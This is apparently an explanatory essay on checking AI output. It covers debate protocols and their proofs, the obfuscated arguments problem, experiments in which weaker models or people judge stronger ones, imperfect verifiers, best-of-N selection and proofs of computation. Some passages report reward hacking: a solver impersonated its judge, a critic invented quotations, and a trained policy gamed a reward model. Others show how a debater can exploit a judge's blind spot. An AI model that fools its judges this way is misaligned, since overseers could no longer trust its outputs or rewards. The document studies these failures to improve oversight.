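Irving and his co-authors proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. A judge who hears one statement from Alice can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes this test?", which make up the class NP. If Bob may reply, the question becomes "is there an x that passes whatever y Bob answers?" With polynomially many turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge consults a black box.

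Optimal play may be far beyond any real system, since Bob has to know the true number of primes in every range. The proposal also depends on a claim, described in the paper as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes and Alice claims that N is prime. She and her opponent, Bob, both know this is false, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Alice argues that N has no factor up to its square root. She divides that range into ten intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and Bob can't tell which without factoring N. If he guesses, Alice divides the interval he chose into ten again. For a number the size of RSA-896, Bob would have to guess right about 135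 times in a row, with a one-in-ten chance each time.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the primality example and notes that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. In this example, if the rules let Bob present his own argument, he can use his Miller–Rabin calculation as a short certificate that N is composite. But an AI system might have good reason to think an argument is wrong, such as long experience with similar cases, without having a certificate or knowing which step is faulty.

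*Doubly-efficient debate*, the 2023 proposal, prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a mistake by checking the steps himself, which takes about as much work as producing them. Alice could not use her argument about intervals, because a full version would have to cover every possible factor.

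For example, Alice might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of human raters would agree it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who agree is close to 75%.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- A person could have checked the whole argument, given enough time.
- The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
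- Small changes in the raters' probabilities don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. A number K measures how much they can add up.

For a fixed K, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem is about how the number of judgements grows, so a practical version of the protocol would need a much smaller constant.

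### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 proposal, lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. Bob gives a probability that each of her subclaims is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then choose one subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

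Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 because the subclaim is true, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is false. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw from both of them no longer helps her.

To win with a true claim, Alice must know whether each subclaim that might come up is true, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion's chance is at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ = 4. A proof of 100 steps that fails if any step fails has ρ = 100. The number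 of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ raised to the number of rounds, so this kind of debate works poorly for such a proof. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims but still gives Alice no reward for false ones, on average, which is the safer way to fail. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. His strategy in the proof uses the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds a similar one. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three co-authors who joined later found and fixed the error.

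*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The paper returns to a single prover, but this can't work for every computation that consults a human judge. If the conclusion depends on each of a million judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all. The paper's protocols cover *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the judgements, the verifier can check a random sample. When more than 1% are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. The prover must also show that the conclusion follows from the judgements, which it can do with an interactive proof.

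Robustness is a reasonable condition for a survey of many studies, but less reasonable for a legal contract, which the paper uses as an example. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the same example and mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A random sample of clauses would probably miss a single misplaced comma.

### Experiments with language models

In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

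In their own experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model could agree or disagree as critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions.

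| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |

Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to show that this holds generally. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so almost all of the benefit came from a single critique. Because the theorems rely on many rounds of debate, this experiment is better evidence for having a critic than for multi-round debate.

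In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used debate to train a model, not just to evaluate its answers. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions to set its reward. When the solver trained alone, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

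Adding a critic, whose reward rose when the solver's fell, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Preventing the collapse in accuracy is more useful than raising the peak, because on problems without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, which is some evidence that another round can help. But the invented quotations are evidence against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with a judge that weak.

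People may be better judges than weak models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and the share of participants who chose the true one rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for either a true or a false statement, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

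Part of the gain from debate may not reflect learning. Confused participants who guessed would have reached 50%, but the group with a single adviser could not have improved this way. Even after the debate, more than four in ten chose the false statement.

When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no prior belief, results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that change was not statistically significant.

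### A judge who gets the last question wrong

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out four claims needed to argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe: the system has become good at the debate game, this skill makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The theorems are mainly relevant to the second claim, and they assume that the judge decides the final small question correctly.

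Even one mistake by the judge can matter. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, is prime, but is right about every other number below a million. Alice can then claim 78,499 primes and add one to the true count for every range that contains 561. Bob's objections narrow the dispute to 561, where the judge rules in Alice's favour. With an error rate of only one in a million, the judge would still get this debate wrong every time, because Alice can choose to lie about the one number the judge misjudges.

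The 2023 theorem allows for raters who disagree at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions. Using several judges could help if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. Voting did not significantly help panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and copies of one model would presumably all be wrong about 561.

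## Verifiers that make mistakes

A bug-free proof kernel never accepts a wrong proof, but most tasks people give language models have no such checker, so developers use less reliable ones. A *test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A *reward model* is a neural network trained, often on human ratings, to score answers. Developers also ask language models to judge whether an answer is right, as in the debate experiments. All of these verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones, so users need to know how much to trust an answer that passes.

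### The share of accepted answers that are right

Suppose a generator is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Out of all the answers, a share pt are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

On a hard programming task, a model might write a correct program 1% of the time (p = 0.01), and the test suite might pass every correct program (t = 1) and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02). Of 10,000 programs, the tests would then accept all 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 298 accepted programs, or 34%, would be correct, even though the tests reject 98% of wrong programs.

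Generating more programs doesn't raise this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that a user who generates N programs and submits a random one of those accepted succeeds with probability

(share of accepted answers that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one program. In the example, success rises from 1% with one program to 9% with ten and 32% with a hundred, and it can never exceed 34%. With a hundred programs there is a 63% chance that at least one is right, but the tests can't tell the user which one.

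Stricter tests can be worthwhile even if they reject some right programs, because the share of accepted programs that are right depends on the verifier only through the ratio f/t. If they reject half of the right programs but let through only 0.1% of the wrong ones, 83% of accepted programs are right. The user must then generate about 167 programs on average to get one that passes, instead of 34.

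A strict verifier does harm when there is only one attempt. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixes real software bugs, with a language model judging its fixes. The agent's single attempts succeeded 32.5% of the time. Discarding those that the judge rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them.

### Resampling against a test suite

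In 2024, some people hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to determine which programs were correct. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted every number to a whole number passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

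Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o however many programs they generated.

Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for wrong programs, since a hidden bug may do more harm than a working program does good. If the penalty for a wrong program is four times the benefit of a right one, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. This is because easy problems produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. If a verifier accepts every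 right program and 2% of wrong ones, 98% of accepted programs are right on a problem where half the model's attempts are right, but only 34% are right on a problem where 1% of its attempts are.

Iyengar's later measurements are consistent with this, even though f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rose with the model's ability. Across 17 models on HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose, for illustration, that Vicuna is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. Then 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs are right and 97% of GPT-4o's. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them, presumably because they are subtler. Because f depends on the generator as well as the tests, developers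 need to measure it again when they change the generator.

### Asking more judges

A majority vote among several judges, like the panels in the debate experiments, helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, often made the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the models.

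Voting amplifies the verdict most judges give, so it raises the share of accepted answers that are right only if it lowers the ratio f/t. On MATH-500, a single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones. A majority of nine such calls accepted 53.4% and 95.5%. In relative terms, acceptance of wrong answers grew by 5.2% and of right ones by only 2.6%, so the ratio rose slightly, and the eight extra calls made almost no difference to overall success. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points when the judges chose among 64 answers.

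### The generation-verification gap

People often say that a model can recognise a right answer more easily than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. A model answers each question many times (128 in their experiments) and then scores its own answers, and a filter keeps those with good scores. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the filtered answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For one question and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, it is

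pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p.

The gap is positive exactly when t is greater than f. A judge can therefore have high accuracy and still be useless. If a model is right 90% of the time and approves everything it writes, its verdicts are 90% accurate, but t = f = 1 and the gap is zero.

The table shows results from Song and colleagues for three sizes of the Qwen-2 model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The Natural Questions figures are for the better of two filters.

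| Parameters | Facts: accuracy (%) | Facts: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy (%) | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

The gap on factual questions is close to zero at every model size. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that doesn't know who wrote a book has no separate way to check a name it has guessed.

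The Sudoku result is more surprising. To check a finished grid, a model only has to confirm that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. The largest model's accuracy roughly tripled when it filtered its answers this way, but the smaller models gained nothing. A check that is easy in the sense of complexity theory helps a model only if the model can carry it out. A few lines of ordinary code would check the grid without mistakes.

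The gap also shrinks as a model is trained on answers it has approved. When Song and colleagues repeated this training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. By then the models produced fewer distinct answers, possibly because they had failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the share of questions for which the model produced a right answer but the verifier failed to pick it. Suppose a model's first answer is right for 30% of questions, at least one of its hundred answers is right for 80%, and the verifier picks a right one for 50%. The verifier has raised accuracy by 20 points, which is roughly the gap Song and colleagues measure. It has also missed a further 30 points, which is the gap Saad-Falcon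 and colleagues measure, so a larger gap is worse under their definition but better under Song's.

### Models as judges of their own work

The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones gain less from checking themselves. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, using essentially the same measure as Song and colleagues. Models gained least from judging their own answers, more when another model from the same family judged them, and most when the judge came from a different family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

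For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, self-checking added almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, these models do benefit from checking, but their first answers already include that benefit. The phrase counts are fairly weak evidence, though, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

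Verification helped most with mathematics, logic and Sudoku, and least with tasks where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

### Facts that models recognise but can't recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a gap for factual questions after all in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight open models on the sentences, two sizes from each of four families. At each stage they asked the models to supply the answer ("What is the cure?") and to judge a proposed one ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?").

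All the models learned to judge answers before they learned to supply them. With enough training the difference usually disappeared, but it returned when Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to supply the earlier answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

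Commercial models behaved similarly on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model judges both claims, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

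These figures are not directly comparable, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a basketball score. The wrong answers also had different sources. Davidson and colleagues made theirs by changing real scores by up to ten points. Song and colleagues asked models to judge wrong answers that the same models had just given, which are the ones they find plausible.

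With p = 0.5, t = 0.80 and f = 0.12 in the formula, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But if GPT-5.4 accepted its own wrong scores as often as the right ones, f would also be 0.80 and accuracy would stay at 50%. Davidson and colleagues did not test this kind of filtering. Their results are good evidence that a model can help settle a dispute between two people, but they don't show that it can correct itself.

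### The generative AI paradox

An earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), seemed to find the opposite of a generation-verification gap. It proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking output without understanding it as well as a person who could produce it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants did two versions of each language task. In one version they wrote a response, such as the next line of a dialogue, and in the other they chose the right response from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing.

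This is compatible with the gap, because West and colleagues compared models with people, while Song and colleagues compared a model's filtered answers with its unfiltered ones. Suppose people score 80% at writing and 95% at choosing, and a model scores 85% and 90%. The model is better at choosing than at writing, even though it outscores people only at writing. West and colleagues' image results follow this pattern. The systems that chose among images were less accurate than people but more accurate than the system that generated images.

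The choice of wrong answers mattered here too. When asked to pick the correct summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right every time if the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may do much better, but the experiment shows that a verifier's accuracy means little unless we know which wrong answers it had to reject.

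### Choosing the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict. In *best-of-N* selection, the user generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how much this helps when score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If one measures both in standard deviations from their averages, then

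quality = ρ × score + remainder,

where the remainder averages zero and is independent of the score. Choosing by score has no effect on the remainder. If the highest of N scores is m on average, the chosen answer's quality is therefore ρm on average. A perfect score, with ρ = 1, would give m, so an imperfect one yields a fraction ρ of the ideal gain, whatever N is.

For N = 100, m is about 2.5, so selecting by a score with ρ = 0.5 improves quality by about 1.25 standard deviations. The number of answers needed to make up for the imperfect score grows quickly. With ρ = 0.5, it takes about 31 answers to match a perfect score with 4, and nearly 3,000 to match a perfect score with 16.

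A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *UniScale* (2026) reports 0.51 between a verifier's scores and the correctness of 105,840 answers. But those answers are either right or wrong, so their quality does not follow a normal distribution and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

Selection can do harm when the normal assumptions don't hold. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless but happens to exploit a flaw in the verifier and gets the highest possible score. The user picks such an answer about 1% of the time with N = 10, and more than 99% of the time with N = 5,000. Measuring ρ would give little warning, because such rare answers hardly affect the correlation across all answers.

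Reddy M and Karmakar saw a decline of this kind in a small experiment with four-instruction programs. As N grew to about 512, a learned scorer that used only surface features selected programs that matched more test cases, but beyond that point its selections matched fewer. At N = 2,048, the selected program matched 10% of its cases on average, barely more than the 8% for a random program. When programs were selected by running them, the figure reached 83%.

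In their larger experiment, a weak scorer's selections stopped improving instead of getting worse, and a stronger scorer's were still improving at N = 4,096. The weak scorer had a correlation of about 0.5 but achieved only 32% of the ideal gain. Language models judging real programs had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% of the ideal gain at N = 32. Best-of-N depends on how well the verifier ranks the few answers at the top, so the overall correlation is a poor guide to the gain outside the normal case.

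### Passing the test without doing the task

Training against a verifier selects more strongly than best-of-N, because the model changes to produce more of whatever scores well. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed reward model, the scores it received rose, but the reward it earned when they ran its programs fell by 90%. In another example, from 2026, the solver in Google DeepMind's debate experiment learned to impersonate the judge.

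A judge can overrate a wrong answer even when the model that wrote it wasn't trying to deceive. Reddy M and Karmakar took 32 ordinary attempts at each of a set of programming problems and picked the attempt that a judge overrated most. The judge scored these attempts 0.53 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 13% of the problems where attempts differed in quality, they found a program that the judge scored at 0.8 or more but that earned 0.2 or less when run. They also asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, but most of what it wrote was correct. Ordinary mistakes were a more serious problem than deliberate ones when attempts were selected for mistakes the judge missed.

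These numbers probably understate the problem, because Reddy M and Karmakar used the standard HumanEval and MBPP tests to decide which programs were correct, and Stroebl and colleagues had already shown that those tests accept some wrong programs.

### Combining weak verifiers

One remedy is to combine many verifiers and give more weight to the more accurate ones. Measuring each verifier's accuracy directly takes many labelled answers. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, instead estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree, and needs labels for only about 1% of the questions.

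Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A third judge that tosses a coin agrees with each of them only 50% of the time. We can tell from these agreement rates that the third judge is useless, even without knowing any of the right answers. Weaver solves equations like these for all its verifiers at once, after discarding the ones that seem worst.

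Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, using Llama 3.3 70B to generate answers and reward models and judges of at most 70 billion parameters to check them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had special training in reasoning, scored 86.7%. Running that many verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate their combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

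The method's weak point is its assumption that judges make mistakes independently. Two judges that always make the same mistakes agree 100% of the time, so the method would rate both as excellent. Iyengar's finding that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers are accepted by at least six of eight judges comes from data that the Weaver team released, so the assumption fails to some extent in Weaver's own setting. In Iyengar's tests, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46–49%. Those tests used answers from an older Llama model, so they don't contradict the published averages, but they show that a verifier can work well for mathematics and poorly for science.

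### Correcting a verifier with real outcomes

Developers can also find out whether some of the accepted answers were right and retrain the verifier on these labels. It makes sense to focus on the answers the verifier ranks highest, because its mistakes do the most damage there. Reddy M and Karmakar found in the larger of their artificial experiments that 300 labels chosen this way improved the verifier more than 3,000 labels for random programs. The advantage disappeared on real code, where the verifier was so weak that the programs it ranked highest were hardly worth labelling.

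A verifier's accuracy also depends on how it learns from outcomes. In one experiment, a small model used test results to adjust a language model judge's scores, which cut the average error in the scores of selected programs from 0.35 to 0.15. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes instead raised the error to 0.40. Neither method led to better selections, but there was little room for improvement because the judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of 40 problems.

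In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train three small models without any labels. The models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference for training. The less a model's answer helps to predict the reference, the more training changes that model. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the benchmark, and the generation-verification gap, as Song and colleagues define it, shrank by 26–40%. Since accuracy rose, the gap probably shrank because the models learned to produce answers that they could previously only recognise, rather than because they became worse at checking. However, this training would reinforce any mistake that all three models share.

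Someone who can't improve the verifier can at least measure its mistakes. Iyengar's method starts with a pilot on tasks with known solutions, typically with 8 to 64 answers per task. It uses the pilot to estimate p, t and f, allowing for correlated mistakes, and then chooses how many answers to generate, from which models, and how strictly to check them. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best option in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The pilot is possible only where somebody can tell which answers are right.

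## When checking costs as much as doing the work

A verifier that never makes a mistake can still take too much work to be useful. With an untrusted generator, every attempt has to be generated and checked, including the wrong ones. This may take more work in total than getting the answer by a trusted method.

### The break-even rule

Let g be the cost of one attempt, c the cost of checking it, and p the chance that the attempt is right. Suppose the check is sound and accepts every right answer, and each new attempt has the same chance of success. It then takes 1/p attempts on average to get an answer that passes. If doing the work by trusted means costs h, using the generator pays when

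(g + c)/p < h.

For example, suppose generating an answer costs g = 1, an answer is right with probability p = 0.5, and doing the work directly costs h = 100. If a check costs 5, an accepted answer costs (1 + 5)/0.5 = 12 on average. If a check costs 60, an accepted answer costs (1 + 60)/0.5 = 122 on average, so doing the work directly is cheaper. One check still costs less than the work, but the user needs two checks on average to get a right answer.

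A cheaper generator would hardly help here, because an accepted answer would cost 120 even if attempts were free. The user needs either a check that costs less than 49 or a generator that is right more than 61% of the time.

Generators often fail on the same problem every time, so retrying may not help. A user can instead try once and do the work by trusted means if the attempt fails. This takes g + c + (1 − p)h on average, which is less than h exactly when g + c < ph, so the rule is the same. If the verifier is imperfect, the user must also count the harm from the wrong answers it accepts.

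### Wei's examples and verifier's law

Wei compares how much work various tasks take to solve and to check. Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished grid is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and many scientific hypotheses are easier to propose than to test.

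Checking a sum can't take much less work than computing it, because a sound checker has to read all three numbers, about 2,700 digits, and the addition itself takes only one small step per column. In sudoku, most of the solver's work goes into guesses that don't appear in the finished grid, so the checker can skip that work.

Another of Wei's examples is less convincing. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, and he thinks any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that photos load but can't see whether strangers can read private messages.

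From such examples, Wei derives what he calls *verifier's law*: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes at most a few seconds.
3. A verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
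4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The verifier can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

The reasoning behind the law is plausible. A neural network learns from feedback on its attempts, and a task that meets these conditions provides a lot of feedback quickly.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. Few popular benchmarks are therefore hard to verify, so we can't tell from the record whether AI would have done worse on benchmarks of that kind.

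He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that guessing and checking can work when all five conditions hold, but it doesn't show that ease of training is proportional to verifiability.

Factoring a 2048-bit RSA number fully meets the first four conditions, but nobody has done it. It fails the fifth, because checking a wrong factor doesn't show how close it was. Wei suggests averaging yes-or-no results over many problems to get a finer score, but the average stays at zero until the generator solves at least one of them. The law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so this example doesn't refute it. But people often can't tell in advance which tasks are possible, so the law is hard to test.

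### Making a check cheaper

Doing some of the work in advance can reduce the effort each check takes. Wei's example is LeetCode, a site whose programming exercises come with test cases. Suppose, in the earlier example, that building a reusable checker takes 300 units of effort and reduces the effort per check from 60 units to 5. Over n problems, each accepted answer then takes 12 + 300/n units on average, which is less than 100 when n is at least 4.

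Users can also run an easy, imperfect test before a check that takes much more effort. Suppose each attempt takes 1 unit of effort to generate and 60 to check, and half the attempts are right. If the test takes 1 unit, passes every right answer and rejects 90% of wrong ones, only 55% of attempts reach the full check. Each attempt then takes 1 + 1 + 0.55 × 60 = 35 units on average, so an accepted answer takes 70 units instead of 122. The full check still catches the wrong answers that the test misses.

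Randomness can help even more. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B by the school method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for a claimed product C that avoids multiplying the matrices:

1. Choose a column r of 1,000 random entries, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two columns.

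Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so each round takes three million. If C is the right product, the columns always match.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the generator returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50), but Cr = (22, 51), so the test rejects C. If r = (1, 0), then A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the test misses the error.

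Each round catches a wrong product with a probability of at least one half. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong, and all the entries of r except the jth are fixed. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two columns in row i by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero for both values. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, just under one in a million, and the test has used 60 million multiplications.

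A single round gives the same bound if each entry of r comes from 2²⁰ possible values instead of two, because at most one value of the jth entry can hide the error. In either version, the generator must send C before it receives r. If it had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put any values in the second column of C without being caught.

### Proofs that a computation ran correctly

*Cryptographic proofs of computation* extend this kind of checking to many other programs, including neural networks. A customer who pays for answers from a large model might use one to make sure that the company didn't run a smaller, cheaper model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main parts of such a proof:

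1. The company publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights (its learned numbers). This is a short fingerprint that stops the company from changing the weights later.
2. It runs the model in exact arithmetic, typically modulo a prime, and commits to the intermediate results as well.
3. It proves the matrix multiplications with the sum-check protocol. For functions that are awkward to write with addition and multiplication, such as exponentials, it proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.
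4. It opens the commitments at chosen positions, which shows that the proof is about the committed numbers.

The company can generate the verifier's questions by hashing its own earlier messages, so that the proof becomes a file anyone can check. The proof can also hide the model's weights.

Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues measured several systems on a data-centre GPU. The slowdown in the table is the proving time divided by the time for the same computation without a proof. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and these systems adjust only a small set of added weights.

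| Computation | Proving (seconds) | Verifying (seconds) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 | near 0 | 249× |
| A 270-million-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | 1,278 | 5.1 | no figure |
| One fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 38.0 | 11.6 | 5,000× |
| One fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 253 | 39.7 | 11,100× |

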